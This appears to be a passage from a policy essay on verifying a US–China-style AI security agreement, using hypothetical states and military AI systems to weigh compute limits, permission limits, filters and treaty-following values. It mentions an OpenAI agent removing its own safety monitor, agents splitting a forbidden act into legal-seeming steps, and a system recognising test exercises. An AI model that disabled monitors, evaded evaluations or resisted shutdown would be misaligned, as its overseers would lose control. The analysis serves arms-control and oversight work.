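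To slow this erosion, the draft agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms. Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, so they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which would make monitoring easier.

A run of 10²⁶ operations is already enough to train a leading model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN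 (2026) worries that computing clusters too small for inspectors to monitor could soon be dangerous. The draft's limit is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶, so for now it would still rule out the runs that train leading models.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using pretraining loss instead, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before its later training. Loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods that a count of operations misses. Developers would promise not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. But, as Kaplan points out, loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or be honest. Two models with the same loss could therefore respond to a shutdown order in opposite ways. Deciding when developers could pass the limit would also still require a way to judge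 AI behaviour.

A limit on computing would also still let a state change an existing model's dispositions. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored buildings and exempts training below 10²² operations from approval. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach that threshold. If each fine-tuning run counts separately, Norvia could train Lantern to be bolder for about 18 days without telling anyone.

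### Limiting what a system may do

Norvia could instead restrict Lantern's actions, whatever its values. It could require an officer's approval for certain actions, withhold the passwords and connections Lantern would need to take them alone, and log everything Lantern does. Estmark could observe some of these limits better than others.

| Limit | What Estmark could observe | How Norvia could get around it |
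|---|---|---|
| Human sign-off | Response times in exercises | Officers approve requests without reading them |
| Physical separation from other networks | The missing connection, if inspectors can visit | Technicians connect the networks later |
| Software permissions | Very little from outside | An administrator changes a setting |
| Tamper-evident logs | Hashes and agreed summary statistics | Norvia uses a system that keeps no logs |

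Physical separation is the easiest to check because, unlike some software limits, it doesn't depend on the system's cooperation. The OpenAI agent that removed its own safety monitor, for example, had enough access to get around a restriction placed on it.

Norvia could also run a filter that checks requests to the system and its answers. Scher and Thiergart expect a ban on all cybersecurity work to be easier to enforce than a ban on offensive operations alone, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. The filter could miss most forbidden requests and still be useful, since a serious violation would probably take many of them. If it had an independent 1% chance of catching each forbidden request, it would have a 99% chance of catching at least one of 500. But someone would have to check whether the flagged requests were real violations, and those requests might contain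 military secrets. Norvia would also have to prove that the filter ran on every copy of the model.

Developers are beginning to let outsiders see how they control their agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing measures of how well people oversee its agents' actions. The company also plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. A rival government could ask for similar figures, but might get little evidence to support them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Norvia would have stronger reasons than Anthropic to withhold evidence about a military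 system.

Restricting a system's actions doesn't help much when its main output is advice, as Lantern's is. Estmark would still need to know something about Lantern's dispositions.

### Which values could both governments accept?

Washington and Beijing won't agree on everything an AI system should value. Chinese rules require models to uphold core socialist values, while American purchasing rules call for ideological neutrality. Probably no answer about Taiwan would satisfy both governments. A security agreement can leave these differences unresolved, because each government can set political rules for its own market and decide which foreign models to allow there.

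Human control is more promising because both presidents endorsed it for nuclear decisions in 2024. Negotiators could try to build on that with rules requiring a system to accept shutdown, stay within its assigned networks and not hide its actions from its operators. The two governments could accept such rules without agreeing on who should command the system or for what purpose.

But these rules mainly prevent accidents. A system under perfect human control will attack Estmark's power grid if Norvia's officers order it to. To protect itself from a deliberate attack, Estmark would want a rule of restraint. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a model that won't carry out a military first strike.

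A system that follows a treaty has to refuse some of its own commanders' orders, so restraint can conflict with human control. Scher and Thiergart expect that states may reject such rules because they fear a model won't put national interests first. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports that expectation. If the American government treats refusals trained into Claude by an American company as a security risk, it is unlikely to welcome refusals negotiated with China.

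One compromise would be a system that refuses the forbidden act but never resists shutdown or retraining. Norvia would keep final control, since it could leave the treaty and retrain the system. Estmark would get a warning only if Norvia announced its withdrawal before retraining the system or if Estmark could detect the retraining.

### A system that manages cyber defence

Suppose Norvia protects its power grid with a system called Rampart, which finds intruders, repairs security flaws and can disable foreign computers that attack the grid. Criminals in a third country then attack the grid through a hacked computer in an Estmark hospital.

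Say Norvia has trained Rampart to follow a treaty that bans attacks on hospitals. Rampart has seconds to decide whether deleting the criminals' software from the hospital's computer counts as an attack, and it may choose a defensible reading of the treaty that allows the deletion. If Rampart consists of several agents, one might map the hospital's network, another write the program and a third run it, each concluding that its own step is legal. *Treaty-Following AI* warns of this problem in teams of agents. If the hospital's computers then fail, Estmark may not be able to tell whether Rampart or the criminals caused it. Still, if the training worked, Rampart might refuse a rash order to shut down the whole hospital network.

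A limit on computing would do little that night, because Rampart already exists. Over several years, it could keep Rampart's successors from becoming more dangerous, but it would also hold back Norvia's defences against criminals, since finding flaws to repair takes largely the same skills as finding flaws to exploit. Scher and Thiergart write that cyber operations are among the uses of advanced AI that outsiders may find hardest to detect, so Estmark might not notice if Norvia secretly used a more capable system.

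Limits on permissions suit Rampart better. Norvia could let it act freely on Norvian computers but give it no route to foreign ones except through a separate gateway that an officer has to open. Rampart could then block the attack at full speed, and only a counterattack would have to wait for the officer.

With Norvia's agreement, Estmark could test part of this arrangement by launching mock attacks from its own computers on a Norvian test network and recording everything that came back. If 300 independent attacks brought no retaliation, Estmark could use the 3/n rule to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the retaliation rate in such exercises was below about 1%. However, Rampart might recognise the exercises, and Norvia could use a different system for real counterattacks.

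The gateway also wouldn't stop an officer from ordering an attack on the hospital. Only the treaty-following version of Rampart might refuse that order, and Estmark would find it very hard to check that Norvia hadn't trained the refusal away. Estmark would do better to negotiate for the gateway first, because Estmark can gather some of the evidence on its own computers and Norvia can accept the limit without weakening its defences at home.
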